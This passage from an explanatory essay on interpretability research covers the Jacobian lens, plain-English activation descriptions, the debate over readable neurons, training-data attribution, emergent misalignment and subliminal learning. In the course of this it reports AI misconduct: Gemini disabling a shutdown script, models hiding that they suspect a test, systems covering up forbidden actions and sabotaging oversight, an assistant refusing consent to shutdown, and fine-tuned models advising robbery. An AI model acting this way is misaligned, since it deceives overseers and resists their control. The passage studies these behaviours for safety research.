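Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Dallas graph predicted what would happen when researchers replaced Texas with California, and it would have been just as useful if a second graph had made the same prediction. This is reasonable for someone who wants to predict or change particular behaviour, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model reached its answer honestly, because two graphs that give the same predictions on every test so far might differ on that question.

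### Google DeepMind changes its aims

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They wrote that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach, but that very incomplete understanding had already proved useful.

The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. For much of 2024 it had judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. But nobody could say how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it slightly would make possible. The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", a test on current models where success would count as progress on a real safety problem. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and it tries simple methods before complicated ones.

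Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Despite years of effort on autoencoders, directions taken from them worked no better than this simple one.

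Researchers could investigate another case without access to the model's activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over the maths, it always complied.

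Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on the announcement, objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work to be useful within ten years. Nanda, Engels and colleagues grant that this may be true, and say their own team disagrees about how much basic research to do. They argue that curiosity-driven work is already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, and that most researchers would do more good by moving towards practical problems.

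The autoencoder work supports one of the team's points, because a practical test revealed in months what reconstruction scores had not. But it does not show that the ambitious goal is impossible, and the team does not claim that it is.

### Anthropic changes its aims

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. His team had mainly tried to explain fully how networks work by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of detail.

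The Gemini case shows why internal methods seemed unnecessary for some problems when models wrote out their reasoning. Lindsey's first reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without doing so. His second is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A transcript may not reveal what led a model to act as it did.

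Work on autoencoders continues. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new "turn-averaged" version. But the company's most prominent methods of 2026 convert activations directly into words.

### The Jacobian lens

The readout in the first section applied a model's final step directly to its earlier layers and got "thing", "jazz", "horn" and "trumpet". That method assumes every layer stores information in the same coordinates. Suppose the final step reads "trumpet" from the second entry of a vector, but an earlier layer stores it in the first entry, as (1, 0), and later layers swap the two. A direct readout of the earlier layer finds 0 in the second entry and misses the word.

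Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with a "Jacobian lens". A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and here it shows how much each entry of the final vector changes when one slightly changes each entry of the earlier one. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones:

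J = average slope of the final vectors with respect to the earlier vector
word scores = final step applied to J × (earlier vector)

In the example, J contains the swap, so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the final step gives "trumpet". Averaging over many texts shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to use, apart from its effect in any one text.

The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In other cases, it showed that the model had detected a bug in a piece of code or identified search results as possibly containing planted instructions. In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the words included "reward" and "bias" for one and "secretly" and "trick" for the other.

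The researchers use the name J-space for the activations that can be described with a few such words at a time. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting an image that comes to mind with the unnoticed control of posture. The comparison concerns function, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

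Interventions give the best evidence that the words matter. A model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour not otherwise seen. This agrees with the earlier result for Sonnet 4.5, although here the researchers also had a word for the direction.

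The researchers also used the theory to make a surprising prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does without an interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

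The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to a minority of positions in the text whose slopes corrupt the average. Their improved lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and learns to give the bad clusters little weight. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Like the original, it only lists words, whereas an attribution graph was meant to show how the model arrived at them.

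### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation vector in words, and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so a description has to carry information about the activations to score well.

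The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team studied. They revealed, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they showed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the method did better than those without it. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which all three successful teams in Marks's exercise had.

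The training does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. A false description that helps the second copy rebuild the vector earns the same reward as a true one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model writing it may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The essay attributes these problems to judging interpretability by its practical results, which allows useful tools to stay in use whether or not they produce understanding.

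The objection is fair, and it also applies to a model's account of how it added 36 and 59. But a wrong description can still help an auditor decide what to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompts, much as the researchers who studied the Dallas example swapped Texas for California before they trusted their graph.

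## Whether single neurons can be read

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and plain-English descriptions all put a second model between the researcher and the network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince the field that neurons were tangled, published an essay arguing that researchers can skip the second model and read the neurons directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire.

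The dispute that followed involves three claims, which need separate evidence. One is that people can give each neuron a sensible label. Another is that the labels predict when the neurons will be active. The most ambitious is that the labelled neurons together explain what the network does.

### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

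On this account, the problem was the old tools, which generated a picture that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contained so many animals, fur and whiskers appeared in these pictures whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the generated pictures activate the network as real photographs do, and also examined what suppressed each neuron.

The other classic case is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as evidence that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons that later layers could decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron decodes the combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He thinks the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and pass this information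 to circuits for both dogs and cars.

Anyone who looks for something that cats and cars have in common will probably find it. The flames and the spray are therefore better evidence than the foxes, because nobody who thought of the neuron as a cat-and-car neuron would have expected it to respond to flames or spray.

Single neurons could be unreadable even if networks did not use superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron still responds to both.

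### An old network with a better design

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a new version with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars.

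Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated features in the same neurons. 高 reports that Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer, yet all ten neurons were readable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected circles.

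This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always make individual neurons respond to several unrelated features. It is weaker evidence about language models, because superposition helps only with features that are rarely active together, and curves are far more common in photographs than most facts are in text.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also compared neurons with principal components, the directions in which a network's activations vary most, in AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1. The neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand. Cammarata could accept this, since he blames the mess in InceptionV1's late layers partly on its architecture. But if he is right, whether neurons are readable depends on the network, and researchers have to check each new design.

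### What counts as one job

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. It is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and up values are two different weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is SiLU(3) × 2, or about 5.7. With an up value of −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector pointing the opposite way. The two signs are called the neuron's poles, and they can have different roles.

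In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for interpretability have all changed since then, so we cannot tell from the two figures how much each change contributed to the difference.

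The estimate depends heavily on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool also assigned it unrelated functions, often because the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word and the tool analysed only earlier words. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and says he included one because early reviewers wanted it.

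He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training, and these develop offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an example from vision in which a neuron for the yellow flowers of oilseed rape ends up responding to broccoli.

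A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a finished neuron is poor evidence for this theory. Watching the associations form during training gives much better evidence. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and he reports that they gradually came to respond to things related to what they already responded to. If he is right, the theory explains something about how training produces a neuron as well as what the neuron does. It does not predict which associations the next neuron will form.

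Even if the first neuron's history makes sense, someone who sees it active still can't tell whether the text contains the letters "iy" or is about home improvement. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several standards. A neuron may respond to a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play a single causal role, and it can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. The paper considers it essential only that the neuron correspond to a single variable that matters in the model's computation, and that splitting it further not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

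### Three measurements on one model

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks called experts.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

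This experiment tests whether the model relies mostly on a few strong activations, not whether people can interpret them. A network whose neurons made no sense to people could also pass. An average can also hide serious damage to a few predictions. The same rise would result if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the remaining one about 330 times less probability.

The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge could tell passages in which the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This tests the descriptions, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to American states in general, the description "Colorado" is too narrow, but a judge using it may still tell the neuron's passages from recipes and computer code.

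Accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it is active and 5% of those where it is not. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

The third measurement is stricter. The judge used a neuron's description to estimate its activation on each token in its strong range, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these estimates. On average, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the procedure could repair at most 0.08 of that, the estimates would repair about 0.058. The description therefore captures much of what the rest of the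 model uses from the neuron, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

But the score is based on removing one neuron at a time, so it does not show that a model would still work if thousands of neurons were replaced with their descriptions. When Gross and colleagues tried to prove a small network's accuracy, they had to allow for errors accumulating from one part to the next. Errors in the descriptions might also accumulate, or they might cancel out, and only an experiment on many neurons at once would settle which.

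The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They probably could not have done this with a badly wrong description. But a description can pass this test and still be incomplete, because the neuron may also respond to things that nobody thought to write about.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the other parts of the model that caused and used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role involving tornadoes. This partly answers the problem with "iy", because a researcher can tell from the surrounding circuit which role a neuron is playing. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

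### What a neuron adds to the model's output

Researchers have usually labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They worked in Anthropic's Fellows Program and read these contributions with the company's Jacobian lens.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the Gospels. In both cases it contributes the name "John", because the software is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated when considered alone, and an existing automatic description of them did not mention the name.

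In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure supports the claim that people can label neurons, as long as the labels describe outputs. It gives little information about how well such labels predict a neuron's activity, since knowing that a neuron adds "John" is not enough to know every context in which it will do so. Because the lens can identify only single tokens, it may also miss a second contribution that no single word expresses.

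### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study measured how many neurons it had to keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. These are the results for the dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token:

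| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process a token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one second per neuron, a person would take more than three days to examine the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token.

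Goodfire's figure of 92.2% also left out the shared expert, a feedforward network that processes every token regardless of routing. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

The router may explain some of the apparent order. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in law regardless of what they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study does not yet include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

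These results weaken the argument that size is no obstacle to reading neurons, but they do not show that the neurons are unreadable. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. According to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

### From labelled parts to a working explanation

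*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives several researchers' reactions to the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but saw no reason to change his overall view of the field. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

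Measurements in the companion paper, which came out three weeks later, answer part of Potts's first complaint. His second complaint and Hilton's are more serious.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person can label every part of a network without knowing how it works. In the counting network, y = h1 − 2h2, the hidden units can be labelled "number of inputs on" and "both inputs on". Both labels are exactly right, and they would still be right if the −2 were −1, but y would then be 1 whenever at least one input is on, instead of only when exactly one is. A reader therefore needs the connection weights as well as the labels to know what the network computes.

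In a language model, the connections can be misleading because neurons in different layers pass information through a narrow residual stream. In the original transformer, all 2,048 hidden units in each feedforward layer wrote to the same 512 entries. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in this stream, at least in models close to full capacity. She argues that the need to save space is greater there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

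The previous section's example of three directions in two dimensions shows how this affects the connections between neurons. If one neuron writes in direction A and a later one reads direction B, the overlap of −0.5 connects them, even if A and B never occur in the same text. Someone with perfect labels for both neurons could then wrongly conclude that the model uses A to suppress B. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer to study these weights because nobody could yet confidently identify particular ones in larger models.

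Goodfire does not rely on neurons alone either. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that feedforward layers are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

Labels are most valuable if they hold in situations that nobody has examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including random words, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and malicious requests. The post also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

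Some evidence suggests that neurons are already useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, although usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing neurons' activations steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. They helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge seem to hide that knowledge without removing it.

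## Predicting what training data will teach a model

Someone who could read every neuron in a language model would still not know which of its training texts made it behave as it does. This training opacity matters most to developers, because they choose the data. They want to know what a dataset will teach a model before they train on it or, failing that, which examples caused the model's behaviour afterwards.

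### Leaving out one example

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain and compare the two models. For a large language model, this would take a full training run per example. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the finished model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

At the end of training, the pulls that the separate examples exert on the weights cancel out. If one example disappears, the others pull the weights to a new balance. How far the weights move depends on how hard the missing example was pulling and on how sharply the training loss curves. For a model trained on N examples, removing example z changes an output f by about

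change in f ≈ (1/N) × (slopes of f) × H⁻¹ × (slopes of the loss on z)

Both sets of slopes have one entry per weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each slope of the training loss changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a model outputs its single weight and is trained with a squared loss on ten examples. Nine have the answer 0 and one has the answer 10, so the best weight is their average, 1. At that weight, the slope of the loss on the example with answer 10 is 2 × (1 − 10) = −18, and H is 2. The formula predicts that removing this example changes the output by (1/10) × (1/2) × (−18) = −0.9. The true change is −1, because the remaining answers are all 0. The estimate gets closer with more examples.

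For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) still applied the method to a model that large. They treated each layer separately, ignored the attention weights, and assumed that a layer's input activations are independent of the slopes passed back from later layers. They also added a constant to the diagonal of H, because the original formula assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which large networks do not have.

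With that last change, the formula estimates something slightly different, namely how the finished model would change if an example counted a little more or less while the model stayed close to its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expected the formula not to capture larger events in training, such as the formation of a circuit.

One test case was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The most influential texts for larger models were generally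 related to the reply by theme rather than wording. Influence was also spread over many texts, which suggests that typical replies do not come from memorising a handful of them.

Surprisingly, the study also found that if a prompt mentions A and the answer is B, a training text has a significant influence only if it mentions A before B.

The team could search only a fraction of the training data, so it probably missed some texts that were more influential than those it found. It also calculated influences for the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned assistant that refused to be shut down.

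### When the same example matters in one run and not in another

The one-weight model from an earlier section was trained on two examples, with answers 1 and 0, and its weight ended at 0.25 or 0.5 depending on their order. Without the example whose answer is 1, the weight would have stayed at 0 in both runs. That example therefore contributed 0.25 in one run and 0.5 in the other, so no single number describes its influence.

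Real networks have the same problem. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that every method it tested was extremely sensitive to the starting weights. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three popular methods gave inconsistent scores when researchers changed only the order of the data. Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors and incomplete training, but also the definition of influence, because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

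In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predict how changes to the training data would affect one particular training run. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, then work back through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output depends on the weight given to each example. To test this, they removed random 1% portions of the data and retrained with everything else unchanged. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model. The method needs training to be "smooth", so that doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines have to be modified to meet this condition.

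In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how an example affects the whole range of models that training might produce. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that measures only changes in the average would have missed the second point.

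An investigator who wants to know why a particular model failed needs to know how the data affected that training run, while a developer deciding whether to use a text in the next model needs to know its effect across runs. Checking the effect across runs takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) had to train a small model, GPT2-small, 2,550 times to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024.

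*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the "distinctive utility" of data attribution methods is explanation. That seems right, because all of them start from a training run and estimate the effect of small changes to its data. They therefore can't be used to predict the effects of a dataset that nobody has trained on yet.

### Insecure code

Advance warning of what the training data would teach would have been useful in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

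According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational control is more informative because its code was also insecure, so the flaws alone cannot explain what the model learned. The assistant's implied reason for writing such code seems to have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

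Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. When the training data mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong. The effect does not require a very large model, as the paper cites a study in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

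Another kind of bad training had harmful effects that the main test missed. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the test's 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

### A character that was already there

The OpenAI team suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice reinforces anything that makes such advice more likely, and making a malicious character more active is an easy way to do that. The model then also shows that character's other habits.

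To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, and changed the strength of each while the model answered questions. The feature with the largest effect was typically active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one.

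This is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through it, because the researchers selected the feature for its effects from a thousand candidates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, still steer the finished assistant.

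In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these characters. They found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening a single one could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for texts connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. Models may plausibly learn these characters from such stories, but only retraining without the stories could establish this.

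There are rival explanations for the effect. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to the erosion of safety training. That cannot fully explain it, because the OpenAI team also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It suggests testing this by training on harmful data while forcing the model to preserve its other characters, then checking whether the assistant still turns malicious.

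The effect is easy to reverse, which fits the idea that the model is switching between existing characters. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 training steps on batches of four correct coding examples reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% just as quickly.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already more active than before, although the models still scored 0% on the questions. But the researchers could measure this only after training the models.

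### Old names for birds

A dataset can also have odd effects when nothing in it is wrong. In a later study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model then answered like someone from the 19th century, even on other subjects. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

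In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding ordinary data can make a model generalise much more strongly from unusual examples. They trained two small open-weight models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an old bird name. When Michael asked general questions, at most 10% of the replies sounded like the 19th century. They then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice get names that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, but stayed low for everyone else. Extra training does not explain the rise, because the rate was 7.7% with the same total number of examples but only 100 old names.

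A simple model shows how this can happen. Let a be how much a request for a bird pushes the reply towards the 19th century, and b how much the name Michael does. The old names only require that

a + b = 1

and training apparently puts most of the effect into a. A general question from Michael involves only b, so the reply sounds modern. The examples with James and Alice then force a to be 0, which leaves b = 1, and everything Michael asks gets an old-fashioned reply.

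The same 600 examples can therefore teach a model almost nothing or a great deal, depending on what else is in the training set. Developers who vet their datasets one at a time can miss such effects, including harmful ones.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to predict. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies, it came to prefer owls.

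The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the connection between the numbers and owls depends on that model's weights and is not one a reader could find.

For a while, the effect seemed as if it might be specific to LoRA, the training method used in most experiments on open-weight models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the preference was passed on best at middling ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

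They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. A student trained with the default system prompt mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

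Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the finding about rank in November. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties on the weights or a larger number of different lists also made high-rank students pick up the preference, so LoRA is only one of several constraints that have this effect.

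Feng and colleagues suspect that constraints favour simple solutions. A student with little freedom cannot fit each list separately, so it makes all of them more likely with one change, becoming a little more like a model that loves cats. Some interventions fit this hypothesis. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) trained students to match only some randomly chosen entries of the teacher's internal vector. Students that matched 500 entries were nearly as biased as the teacher, but the bias largely disappeared in those that matched only one. So the signal is simple but spread widely across the vector. When Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference came back.

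The lists were the same in the 3% and 87% cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference by studying the lists alone. A forecast also has to consider the model, the training settings and, as the bird names show, the rest of the training data.

### Forecasts made before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to read a dataset's effect from the model's own activations. They run the untrained model on the dataset, average its activations at the last token of each example, and add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions:

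new activation = old activation + α × average activation on the dataset

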